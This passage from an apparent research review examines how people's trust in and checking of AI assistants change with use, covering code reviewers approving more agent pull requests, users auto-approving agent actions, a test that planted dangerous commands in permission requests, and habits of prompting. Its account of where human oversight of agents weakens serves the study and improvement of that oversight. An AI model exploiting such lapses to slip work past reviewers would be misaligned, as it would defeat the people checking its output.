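Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. After an 80-minute lecture with demonstrations and a small exercise, 49.3% of the students trusted it more than before and 16.9% trusted it less. They then had ten days to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines. After that project, 39.4% said they trusted Copilot more than after the lecture, and 36.6% said they trusted it less.

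The students' reasons for changing their trust in Copilot mostly came from what they had seen it do. Among those whose trust rose, 57% mentioned correct code, and among those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. More than a third of all the students said that Copilot needed a competent programmer, for example to find the right file when it couldn't. On average, the students came to rate its output as closer to that of a highly competent person, but still disagreed slightly with the statement that they believed its output even when they weren't certain it was correct.

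That is encouraging, but Shah and colleagues measured what students felt, not how often they accepted bad code, so the study can't show whether their trust became more accurate. Running a program also gives incomplete feedback, because a security flaw doesn't stop it from running. In an earlier experiment by Perry and co-authors, which Shah and colleagues cite, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but felt more confident that it was secure.

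### Can knowledge take the place of feedback?

Someone who knows a subject well can recognise a wrong answer without being told. Even the students to whom Jones and colleagues gave no feedback showed signs of this. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But students who had resisted several false claims were no less likely to follow the same assistant later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

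Older research on human advisers gives more reason for optimism. In a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people who received advice about the dates of historical events learned which advisers were good, even though they got no feedback. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450, for example, is obviously a poor one. Questions with only two possible answers offer fewer such clues. Jones and colleagues also made sure that participants had been wrong about half of the questions they discussed, so they couldn't judge the assistant by comparing its answers with their own. People who ask an assistant about their own field are right more often than that, and they may learn more about how reliable the assistant is than these students did.

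Participants who rated themselves as more expert, however, were no harder to persuade. Those who were both confident and correct resisted false claims better, but 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

Professionals do better than this, but they still miss many of an assistant's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician's own diagnosis or treatment was correct and the model's was wrong, the physician kept the correct one 64.6% of the time. That figure was 92% when the model's advice had no supporting citation and 35% when it had one, though the citations would explain only part of that gap if the cited advice was also more plausible.

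People can also notice an error and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with deliberately inserted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%).

Knowing a subject can also make people reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews evidence that experts tend to rely on AI too little and beginners too much, and attributes this mainly to people's sense of their own competence. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, beginners followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often than experienced tutors did. But the tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions, and the beginners were more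 accurate overall because they trusted the AI more and it was usually right.

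## Do experienced users check less, and when is that a mistake?

Few experiments last long enough to show what people do after months with an assistant, but programmers' records provide some of this evidence. A coding agent usually submits a finished change to a program as a *pull request*, which someone reviews before the change becomes part of the program. The code-hosting website GitHub keeps a dated record of every review in public projects, so researchers can follow the same reviewer for months.

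These records show that people approve more of an agent's work as they gain experience. The records seldom show how good the work was, so it is much harder to tell whether people are right to do this.

### Four hundred reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents such as Copilot and Devin. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths. Reviewers approved the agent's work in 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% of reviews to 5.6%. The rest of the reviews contained comments but no verdict, so the low approval rates don't mean that people rejected most of the code.

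Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on particular lines of code, down from 1.01 per review to 0.79. But only 52% of reviewers became more approving between the first and second halves of their reviews, while 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

To test whether these reviewers were becoming more lenient with everyone, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human-written code from the same projects, where 728 people had reviewed code from both humans and agents. In January 2025 reviewers approved human-written code more often than agents' code (37.8% against 30.7%). By June they approved agents' code about ten percentage points more often, and approval of human-written code had fallen to 29.1%. General leniency would have raised both rates. But these are monthly averages, and different people were active in different months.

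The agents could also have improved, since their developers updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues give two reasons to think this isn't the whole explanation. Approval tracked the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it tracked the date, and among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin. Neither reason is conclusive. A person's review count rises over time, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so it is hard to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. The similar increases across agents could also mean that several agents improved over the same months.

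However, the median time between a pull request's submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This could reflect more careful reading or longer waits, since the figure includes the time before a reviewer first looked at the pull request. A reviewer with a growing backlog might well start later and read faster.

Yu and colleagues consider earned trust, pressure from the backlog and habit as explanations for the rise in approval rates. They favour habit, mainly because the people whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, because most comments on code point out something to fix. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even from a perfectly attentive reviewer. The study did not measure code quality, and Yu and colleagues accept that the rise in approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

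A follow-up from September, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), makes the habit explanation a little less likely. It has the same lead author and uses the same data, so it isn't an independent replication. It confirmed the rise in approval, from 30.5% in the first half of the average person's reviews to 36.6% in the second. But if people were reviewing out of habit, their comments should have become emptier, and the researchers found no such decline. They measured how varied and how predictable the wording was, how often comments referred to specific code, and how often they contained a question or a proposed action. None of the four measures fell steadily with experience. People wrote fewer comments over time, but the average length barely changed, from 17.6 words in the first tenth to 17.5 in the last.

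The researchers had also expected reviewers' language to change before their decisions did, which would have given project managers an early warning. Instead, approvals changed before the specificity of the comments did. Each reviewer's later comments differed in content from their earlier ones, but the direction of the change varied from person to person. The differences could come from a change in the reviewers or in the code they were reading. Half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, so the measures may also have been too crude to detect a small decline in care.

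### Watching instead of approving

Users can approve more actions automatically and still supervise an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

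But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop), while more experienced people did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users vet each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong.

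This is plausible, and it may be a better use of attention. Anthropic later reported, in an August announcement about Claude Code, that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan is shorter than the actions that follow from it, and a mistake in it does more harm, so it makes sense to check plans most carefully.

A rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users are watching more closely. Users who approve each action can object by refusing permission or interrupting, but once they turn off permission requests, they can only interrupt. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of turns and refuses an action in another 10%. If she later approves everything automatically and interrupts 9% of turns, her interruptions have nearly doubled, but her objections have fallen from 15% to 9% of turns.

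Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, Anthropic found that users interrupted 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each step. People who disliked the agent also never reach 750 sessions. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the report came out the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five a day. The Decoder points out in its news article on the findings, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, that even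 experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. But half of all turns last under about 45 seconds, and a user can watch a turn closely without finding a reason to stop it.

Figures from Anthropic's own staff come closer to showing that users' growing trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. However, Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

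Handing over more work can also go with better results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions, in which the agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. Novices' sessions met the strictest standard of success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. But an "expert" here is someone who knows the subject of the task, even if they are new to the agent. A model rated expertise based partly on what users asked the agent to verify and how often they corrected it. Careful checking therefore helped users get rated as experts, so the result doesn't show that experts can safely check less.

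### Can checking be a habit too?

Outside programming, researchers mostly have to ask people whether they check. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university of applied sciences three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. Participants reported less confidence that they could prove an answer correct when the problems were harder. Of four mathematics problems, they answered the easiest correctly 95% of the time and the hardest 48% of the time.

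The surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, so the rise in daily use was from 11 people out of 21 to 22 out of 23. Some participants left and others joined between surveys, and the share of students grew from 43% to 61%. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers ran no significance tests. It is useful as a pilot, but it can't show that using AI made anyone worse at checking.

One of the study's smaller findings is that the share of participants who used AI to check whether something was correct rose from 52% to 70%. This deserves a larger study because if people use an assistant to check an assistant's answer, they may feel that they check as much as ever while catching fewer mistakes.

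Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, questions the assumption that people check an assistant because they distrust it. Of the 153 people surveyed, most of whom used chatbots daily, 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trust its answers. There was almost no correlation between the two (0.01). If people who trusted chatbots more checked them less, the correlation would have been clearly negative. Some participants said they usually trusted the answer but always checked it anyway. Pyae compares this to proofreading, which good writers do without suspecting any particular sentence.

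People also said they checked some kinds of answers more than others. About 68% said they always verified facts and 52% numbers, but only 37% said they always verified creative ideas. This is consistent with people having settled routines for different tasks.

However, the survey does not rule out a modest link between trust and checking. Pyae asked one question about each, and imprecise answers tend to hide a correlation. When he removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation moved to −0.12, with a margin of error that extended to −0.28. The participants were mostly young students in technical subjects, and they may have overstated how much they checked.

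Pyae compared different people at one moment, so even a correlation of exactly zero wouldn't show that people keep checking as they gain experience. How much each person checks could depend on how careful they are, whatever they think of the assistant, even if everyone checks less this year than last. To find out whether people check less over time, a researcher would have to follow the same people and record what they do.

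If Pyae is right, though, habit can help as well as harm. Dorota already glances at the names and amounts out of habit. She could also make a habit of looking up the interest rate whenever a customer has hired a lawyer. She would then check the important letters even when all her recent ones have been fine and she has no reason to suspect a mistake.

### One approval rate, two explanations

The code-review study didn't measure quality, and without that measure, a rising approval rate can come from either a better agent or a less careful reviewer. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, and an agent produces 100 outputs, 80 of them good. The table shows what happens if the agent improves, and what happens if the agent stays the same but the reviewer becomes less careful and approves 85% of good outputs and 45% of bad ones.

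| | Good outputs | Bad outputs | Good ones approved | Bad ones approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 20 | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| The agent improves | 95 | 5 | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| The reviewer slackens | 80 | 20 | 68 | 9 | 77 |

The approval rate alone can't distinguish the second row from the third, because approvals rise from 68 to 77 in both. In the second row, the reviewer is as careful as before and lets only one bad output through, while in the third, nine get through.

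In general,

approval rate = g × a + (1 − g) × b

where *g* is the share of outputs that are good, *a* is the share of good outputs that the reviewer approves, and *b* is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer approves. The records give the left side of the equation and none of the three quantities on the right. More reviews would measure the approval rate more precisely without solving this problem.

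Comments and delays don't solve the problem either, because they also depend on both the code and the reviewer. A researcher needs some outputs whose quality is known independently of the review.

### Planted mistakes

A manager can estimate *b* by planting mistakes in a reviewer's normal work. If the reviewer approves 18 of 40 planted mistakes, *b* is about 45%. The manager should also mix in outputs known to be good, to measure *a*. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

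With both numbers, the manager can also work out whether the agent has improved, because

g = (approval rate − b) / (a − b)

This gives (0.77 − 0.45) / (0.85 − 0.45) = 80% in the third row of the table, so the agent is no better than before. It gives (0.77 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 95% in the second row.

A handful of seeded errors isn't enough for the manager to reliably tell the careful reviewer in the example from the slack one. With ten, the careful reviewer would approve four or more about 12% of the time, and the slack one would approve three or fewer about 27% of the time. With 40 seeded errors and a dividing line at 13 approvals, the manager would misjudge each reviewer about 4% of the time. But 40 errors are a lot for one person's working week, and someone has to make sure that none of them ends up in the finished program.

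Researchers can avoid this by testing many people with one planted error each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test, in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

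About 17% of testers caught the dangerous command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. This resembles the cockpit experiments, in which people missed more failures the longer everything had gone well. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click through requests without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner, which could account for part of the drop. The decline also happened within a single session, so it isn't evidence about the effects of months of use.

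The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a dangerous command couldn't harm their own projects, and people probably take more care with their own files. Another reason for caution is that Anthropic published the result to support a commercial decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check. Still, the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous, and a typical bug is far harder to see. The test gives good reason to doubt that someone who approves 97% of requests is reading them.

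### What happens after approval

Planting errors is unnecessary if someone later finds out which approved outputs were bad. In the example, 4 of the 68 outputs approved at the start are bad, or about 6%. That share falls to about 1% if the agent improves and rises to about 12% if the reviewer checks less carefully, so defects found after approval would distinguish the two cases even though the approval rate does not.

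*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. By April 2026, output per person had nearly doubled. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Yet engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of the changes, and fixes after approval stayed flat.

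The lost scrutiny may not have been worth much, but automated reviewers had also taken on a lot of the work, and by then they covered more pull requests than people did. Some faults also take longer than a few months to surface. And when the number of changes doubles, a steady share of reverted changes means twice as many reverts.

A better agent could also have hidden a decline in how carefully people review its work. Suppose the agent in the example improves from 80 good outputs to 89 while the reviewer becomes less careful, as before. The reviewer now approves about 81 outputs, and about 6% of those are bad, the same as at the start. The company would see no change in quality and conclude that its reviews worked as well as ever. If an update then made the agent worse, the reviewers would no longer catch the extra errors, and the company would discover that its reviews had deteriorated.

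Data like He and colleagues' are still scarce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written code, calls for studies that follow each change after approval and connect its later defects to what happened in the review. Such studies could show whether individual reviewers who became quicker to approve also approved more bad code.

Even then, a person who misses more errors hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because checking less can make sense when errors are rare or minor. In the example, the slack reviewer lets five more bad outputs through in every hundred. That may be worthwhile if each takes a minute to fix and the reviewer saves an hour, but it is a serious mistake if the program handles payments.

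Planting errors in both trivial and important work would help show whether someone has sensibly cut back on checking or now approves work out of habit. Someone who has cut back sensibly will miss more errors in the trivial work but catch about as many as before in the important work, while someone who approves out of habit will probably miss more in both. Dorota could be tested with a wrong interest rate in a routine reminder and the same wrong rate in a letter to a customer's lawyer.

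### Taking the assistant away

Seeded errors show whether people catch mistakes with the assistant available, but not why they miss them. One office manager may accept a bad settlement whose problem she would have seen if she had stopped to think, so she needs a reason to check. Another may need practice because she can no longer judge whether a settlement is fair.

A *withdrawal test* can separate them. The researcher takes the assistant away and measures people's *unaided performance*. The test is especially useful for deference, where there may be no wrong fact to catch.

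The result is easy to misread because people usually do worse when they lose a useful tool, even if using it never harmed them. An accountant without a spreadsheet works slowly but may know as much about accounting as ever. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for separating the effect of losing the tool from any harm caused by using it. They use the term *residual human state* for what a person carries forward after using an AI, such as skill, judgement, willingness to rely on it and any biases picked up from it. Their central claim is that we can't infer this state from good results with the AI.

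They define the effect of using an AI as a difference between two histories:

effect = state after one history − state after the other

for people who started out the same. No one can live through both histories, so researchers have to compare groups, ideally by assigning people to them at random.

A made-up example shows why the second group matters. Suppose office managers score 70 out of 100 at settling disputes before they get an assistant, 85 with it, and 66 when researchers take it away after a year. The 19-point drop shows how much the assistant contributes to their work. To interpret the fall from 70 to 66, researchers need to compare it with the scores of similar managers who had no assistant. If those managers improved from 70 to 74 through practice, the users are eight points behind where they would have been. If those managers instead fell to 62, perhaps because the second test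 was harder, the users are four points ahead.

The comparison group could also use AI, such as an assistant that asks for the user's own view first, which would show whether the assistant's design makes a difference. Yu and colleagues' study included human-written code as a comparison. This made general leniency an unlikely explanation, but it couldn't show how the same reviewers would have treated agents' code if they had seen less of it.

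The timing of the test also matters. People may be rusty on the first day without an assistant and recover within a week, so a single test can't distinguish a lasting loss from a brief one. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn that a smaller gap between the groups on a later test doesn't necessarily mean the users have recovered, because the comparison group may have got worse instead.

A single score can hide changes in opposite directions. In a study by Vicente and colleagues, 86 medical students practised a simulated diagnosis task, some of them with an AI that was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one difficult type. When they later worked alone, the students who had used the AI did slightly better on cases like those it had got right, but they also repeated its mistake on the difficult type. An average over all cases would have hidden both effects, and it would have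 depended on how many difficult cases the test included.

The choice of test cases can mislead in another way. In a related experiment, researchers later tested 289 medical students without AI on 30 cases that followed a rule nobody had told them. The correct answer to all 30 was "positive", so a student could score well either by having learned the rule or by having become more inclined to answer "positive". An approval rate has the same weakness, and in both situations the test has to include cases where the right answer is no.

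## How do habits of asking form?

Chat logs suggest that people settle on a way of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions. By her fiftieth session, Dorota was typing "reply, firmly" where she had once written three full sentences. She may also have formed a habit of using the assistant for every overdue invoice. In an experiment, using an AI for one task made people more likely to use it for the next one a few minutes later. Researchers know much less about how prolonged use changes what people ask.

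### A few wordings for many tasks

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) follows 7,955 people through about 140,000 sessions from April 2023 to May 2024. The sessions come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to the models behind ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats. The study covers only the first message of each session, written before the assistant's replies could influence the wording.

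A message contains both what a person wants and how they ask for it. To separate the two, the researchers used a method from their earlier paper, *Show or Tell?*, which splits a message into the task, any background material, any role for the assistant, and the remaining wording. In "Please write a reminder letter. The customer is forty days late", the task is to write a reminder letter and the second sentence is background. The remaining wording is "Please", followed by a slot for the task and a slot for the background. A request for a birthday poem could use the same wording.

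The researchers then had a language model turn each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings get similar directions. The distance between two texts is

distance = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between their vectors, so identical texts have a distance of zero.

As people had more sessions, their wording changed less from one session to the next. This trend almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of each person's sessions, which is good evidence that people's wording settles over time.

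They also counted how many different kinds of task and wording each person had used. A wording counted as new if it was at least 0.125 away from every kind the person had used before, and the same rule applied to tasks. For the 2,032 most regular users, the averages after *n* sessions closely followed two formulas:

kinds of task = 0.645 × n + 0.898

kinds of wording = 1.004 × ln(n + 0.768) + 0.450

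| Sessions | Kinds of task | Kinds of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

People kept bringing a new kind of task to about two sessions out of three, but by the twentieth session they tried a new kind of wording only about once in twenty.

This way of counting is coarse. Two strangers' wordings were only about 0.16 apart on average, so a person could drop "please" without the change counting as new. The researchers got the same pattern with stricter and looser cut-offs, though the counts changed. The flattening curve is also weaker evidence of a habit forming than the shuffling test. Someone who started with three or four ways of asking and picked one at random each time would soon use them all, which would produce a similar curve.

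However, the same person words requests differently for different tasks. Zhu and colleagues sorted the requests into types such as coding, editing and emotional support, and found that these differences were larger than chance would explain. Wording differed most for emotional support. We would expect this if particular situations trigger particular wordings.

The researchers point out that chatbots give a usable answer to almost any request, which may explain why people stop experimenting so soon. A user who gets a mediocre summary may conclude that the assistant can't do better, when a different request would have produced a good one. Dorota sees the letter she gets from "reply, firmly", but not the one she would have got if she had mentioned that the customer is the owner's cousin.

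In WildChat, the distance between different users' wordings stayed about the same however many sessions they had. It should have shrunk if practice taught everyone the best way to ask. People may be settling for whatever works well enough, or different styles may suit different people. Style may also have made little difference to the answers. WildChat has no record of whether users were satisfied, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

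### Do the first few sessions set the habit?

The researchers make the stronger claim that the words people happen to use early on shape how they ask later, an effect they call *priming*. They picked 13 words and phrases and checked whether each person had used them in their first five sessions. People who had used "please" in those sessions used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else, a ratio of 11.5. Across the 13 words and phrases, the ratio ranged from 5.7 for "I" to 49.4 for the greeting "hi". It was only a little over two for the letter "b" and for commas, which were included for comparison.

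But a ratio this high could also arise because some people consistently say "please" more often than others. Suppose that 150 people out of 1,000 write "please" in 40% of their sessions, the other 850 write it in 1%, and nobody ever changes. About 138 of the polite people and 42 of the others will use the word at least once in their first five sessions. In later sessions, these 180 people will use it about 31% of the time, and everyone else about 1.6% of the time. The ratio is about 20, which is larger than the real one. The low ratios for "b" and commas don't help rule out this explanation, because people differ much less in how often they use the letter "b" than in how often they say "please".

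Zhu and colleagues anticipated this objection and tried to answer it with a statistical model:

log-odds of using the word in session k = β₀ + β₁ × (used it early) + β₂ × k + b

*b* is each user's own tendency to use the word, and β₁ is meant to capture the effect of early use after accounting for that tendency. The estimates of β₁ were large. For "please", they correspond to 79 times the odds of using the word later. The researchers conclude that differences between users can't be the whole explanation.

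That conclusion doesn't follow. Whether someone said "please" early and their general tendency to say it both stay the same across later sessions, so those sessions can't show how much each contributes to the person's steady politeness. A standard model of this kind separates the two by assuming they are unrelated. But people who are generally polite are more likely to have said "please" early, so β₁ includes much of the effect of their general tendency. The same model would also produce a large β₁ in the made-up population, where no priming took place.

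More logs of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because users chose their own first words. An experimenter would have to randomly assign new users different example requests and see whether their phrasing still differed months later. The researchers say their data can't support causal claims. Many of the "first" sessions probably weren't people's first with an assistant, since ChatGPT had been available for months before WildChat began.

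Another set of logs gives some support to the idea that people simply differ. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the three months before, so that they could follow people from roughly their first conversation. From early on, heavy users wrote longer sentences than light users and brought more professional tasks. Individuals changed little over time. Their sentences got only 6–10% longer, and the differences between light and heavy users were roughly ten times as large as the changes within each person.

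These logs are better than WildChat for following individuals, because Microsoft could identify users by their accounts and cookies. WildChat identifies them only by a scrambled internet address, which several people may share. WildChat's users are also unusual in how often they ask about programming. Even the least active did so in 14.5% of their conversations, compared with 5.1% for the least active Bing users. However, Hicke and Tomlinson didn't measure politeness or turns of phrase, and their averages could hide people changing in opposite directions. Stable differences and early priming could both contribute to these habits.

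### A new model reopens the question

People who have settled into a way of wording their requests can change it when they try a new model. The WildChat site began with GPT-3.5 and in October 2023 added a page with the same design for the newer GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues found 246 people who had got used to GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4. Their last few requests to GPT-3.5 were worded almost identically to one another. Their first requests to GPT-4 typically differed from those by 0.1 to 0.2, about as much as a beginner's early requests differ from each other.

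The researchers interpret this as a return to exploration. But they compared people's new wordings with their old ones, so someone who adopted a single new wording and kept it would produce the same result. People also chose when to switch models, and some may have done so because they had a new kind of problem. The result does show that a seemingly fixed wording can change when the user knows the model is different. Users who don't notice an update have no such cue and may keep using requests that suited the old model better.

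### Reaching for the assistant again

People decide whether to use an assistant before they decide how to phrase a request. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this choice, with 2,691 participants. The tasks were small, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding another word for "enjoy". Each had a harder version, such as adding seven numbers, but even those took less than five minutes.

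In the experiment on carryover, the researchers randomly divided 592 US adults into five groups. Two groups had to use a chatbot for a pair of tasks, either easy or hard. Another two did the same kinds of tasks on their own. The fifth group filled in a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could use the chatbot or not.

People who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started on their own. Comparison with the questionnaire group shows that starting with the chatbot made people more likely to use it later, but starting alone didn't make them less likely to. Psychologists have found a similar carryover with internet search.

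Many participants said that they had chosen whichever way was faster, but people are poor judges of that. In another of the experiments, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take, and 1,001 people did them, either alone or with the chatbot:

| | Alone | With the chatbot | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

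The actual saving was small enough to be chance. On the easy tasks, the chatbot made people about ten seconds slower.

People accurately predicted how long the task would take them alone, but underestimated how long it would take with the chatbot. They seem to have overlooked the time needed to write the request, which averaged 48.7 seconds, longer than they had expected the whole task to take with the chatbot's help. A habit of writing short requests can therefore make the assistant worth using for smaller tasks. People who copied and pasted the task as their request finished in about 66 seconds, compared with 102 seconds for those who wrote their own.

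Using the chatbot didn't correct the mistake. In the carryover experiment, people who had started with it were less likely than the others to agree that working alone was faster. They had little chance to find this out, because they had done the first tasks only with the chatbot. Someone who gives every small task to an assistant never learns how long those tasks would take without it.

Even so, it may be wrong to call this use of AI inefficient. In the experiment that timed people, those with the chatbot rated the tasks as less effortful, at 1.74 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.36 for people working alone. The reduction was smaller than people had predicted, but someone might reasonably prefer pasting to thinking even if it takes as long. In the other two experiments, people who used the chatbot reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, but they had chosen whether to use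 it, and people who find a task hard are more likely to ask for help.

The carryover also doesn't amount to a habit. The researchers measured it within minutes, and they acknowledge that it could be simple inertia. One participant said they were "already using the chatbot", and another used it "because it was there". Telling people to use the chatbot at the start may also have suggested that the researchers wanted them to use it. It would take a much longer study to find out whether many small carryovers add up to a lasting habit.

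People also use assistants more often than their stated preferences would predict, which suggests that they don't deliberate much. When the researchers asked one group how they would prefer to do each task, the group chose AI 33% of the time. A separate group did the tasks with a chatbot on the page and used it 47% of the time. On the easy tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. People may be unaware of how readily they turn to AI, or they may find a chatbot more tempting when it is directly below the answer box. Either explanation would have much the same effect in an office where every program has a built-in assistant.

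### Do people's requests get shorter?

Like Dorota's requests, those in public chats now leave more for the assistant to work out. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 messages to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share by link. The share of task requests that named the action, such as "translate" or "summarise", fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. A user might instead type just "to English", or paste in an essay without saying that it needs editing. The share of requests with "please" or other polite wording fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

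Some of the drop came from messages later in a conversation, where "try again" is enough. But the share of first messages that named the action also fell, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Šekrst and Karlić think people have learned how much the assistant can infer, which seems plausible because 2025 models were better at inferring what users meant.

It's still weak evidence that any one person changed. ChatGPT gained many users between the two years, and the researchers say they can't separate new users from old ones who had adapted. New users can make such comparisons misleading. In the Bing logs, sentences across all users lengthened over the six months by about three times as much as any individual's did, mainly because people who joined later wrote differently.

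The Bing users' longer sentences don't necessarily contradict the shared chats, because a message can be long without naming an action, as when someone pastes in a four-page contract without instructions. Keen users may also be changing in the opposite direction from everyone else. Šekrst and Karlić found the reverse of their main results in a preliminary sample from an online forum where people discuss ChatGPT and swap advice on prompts.

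### Do the questions get narrower?

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) proposes that long use of an assistant narrows what people ask. People's existing beliefs shape their questions, and the assistant adapts its answers to them. Over time, people keep returning to some possibilities, stop considering others, and become more confident without learning anything new. The paper doesn't test this conjecture.

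The closest thing to a test comes from the Bing logs. Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model sort each conversation into one of nine purposes, such as looking up a fact or generating text, and one of thirty subjects. They then divided each person's active days into quarters. Between the first quarter and the last, the number of different purposes and subjects fell by roughly 10–30%. This is compatible with the finding that WildChat users kept bringing new kinds of task, because that study sorted tasks much more finely. For example, Dorota could bring a new kind of letter every week while using the assistant only for letters.

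A smaller range isn't necessarily a loss, because people may try an assistant on many things, find out what it does well and stick to that. The numbers would also fall if people had fewer conversations on each active day. When the researchers repeated the analysis on WildChat, the less active users explored more over time, and the most active showed no significant change.

In other logs, people's use appears to broaden. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that participants used ChatGPT for a wider range of purposes over time, including many more questions about health and mental health. In its March report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The ten most common tasks made up 20.7% of the longer-standing users' conversations and 22.2% of the newer users'. This comparison is weak evidence that any individual's range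 grew, because a group's use can be varied even if each person does only one thing.

The longer-standing Claude users also made more demanding requests. The schooling needed to understand a request rose by almost one year for each year since the user had joined. These users were more likely to work through a task with Claude in several rounds and less likely to hand it over. Their conversations succeeded about four percentage points more often than newer users' did, even after Anthropic accounted for task type, model and country, although Claude judged which conversations succeeded.

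People may have learned to ask better questions. Alternatively, early users may have been more skilled to begin with, and users who got poor results may have left. Anthropic acknowledges both of these alternatives, and the Bing logs are good reason to take them seriously, because heavy Bing users differed from other users from the start.

The assistant can also influence what people ask by suggesting the next question. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that conversations in which participants took up a suggestion from the model quadrupled over the period it covers, and that the rise was most noticeable after the release of GPT-4o. People may have become more willing to follow suggestions, or the newer model may have made four times as many and people accepted the same share as before.

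Counting subjects and purposes also can't show whether people consider fewer alternatives within a subject. If Dorota stopped asking what a customer might object to and asked only what to offer, the subject would probably stay the same. In a better study, researchers would follow the same people for a year or more and record how often they asked for a second option or an argument against their own view. The researchers would also need to ask them about decisions made without the assistant, because chat logs don't include questions people have stopped asking.

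## Does instant help make people give up sooner on their own?

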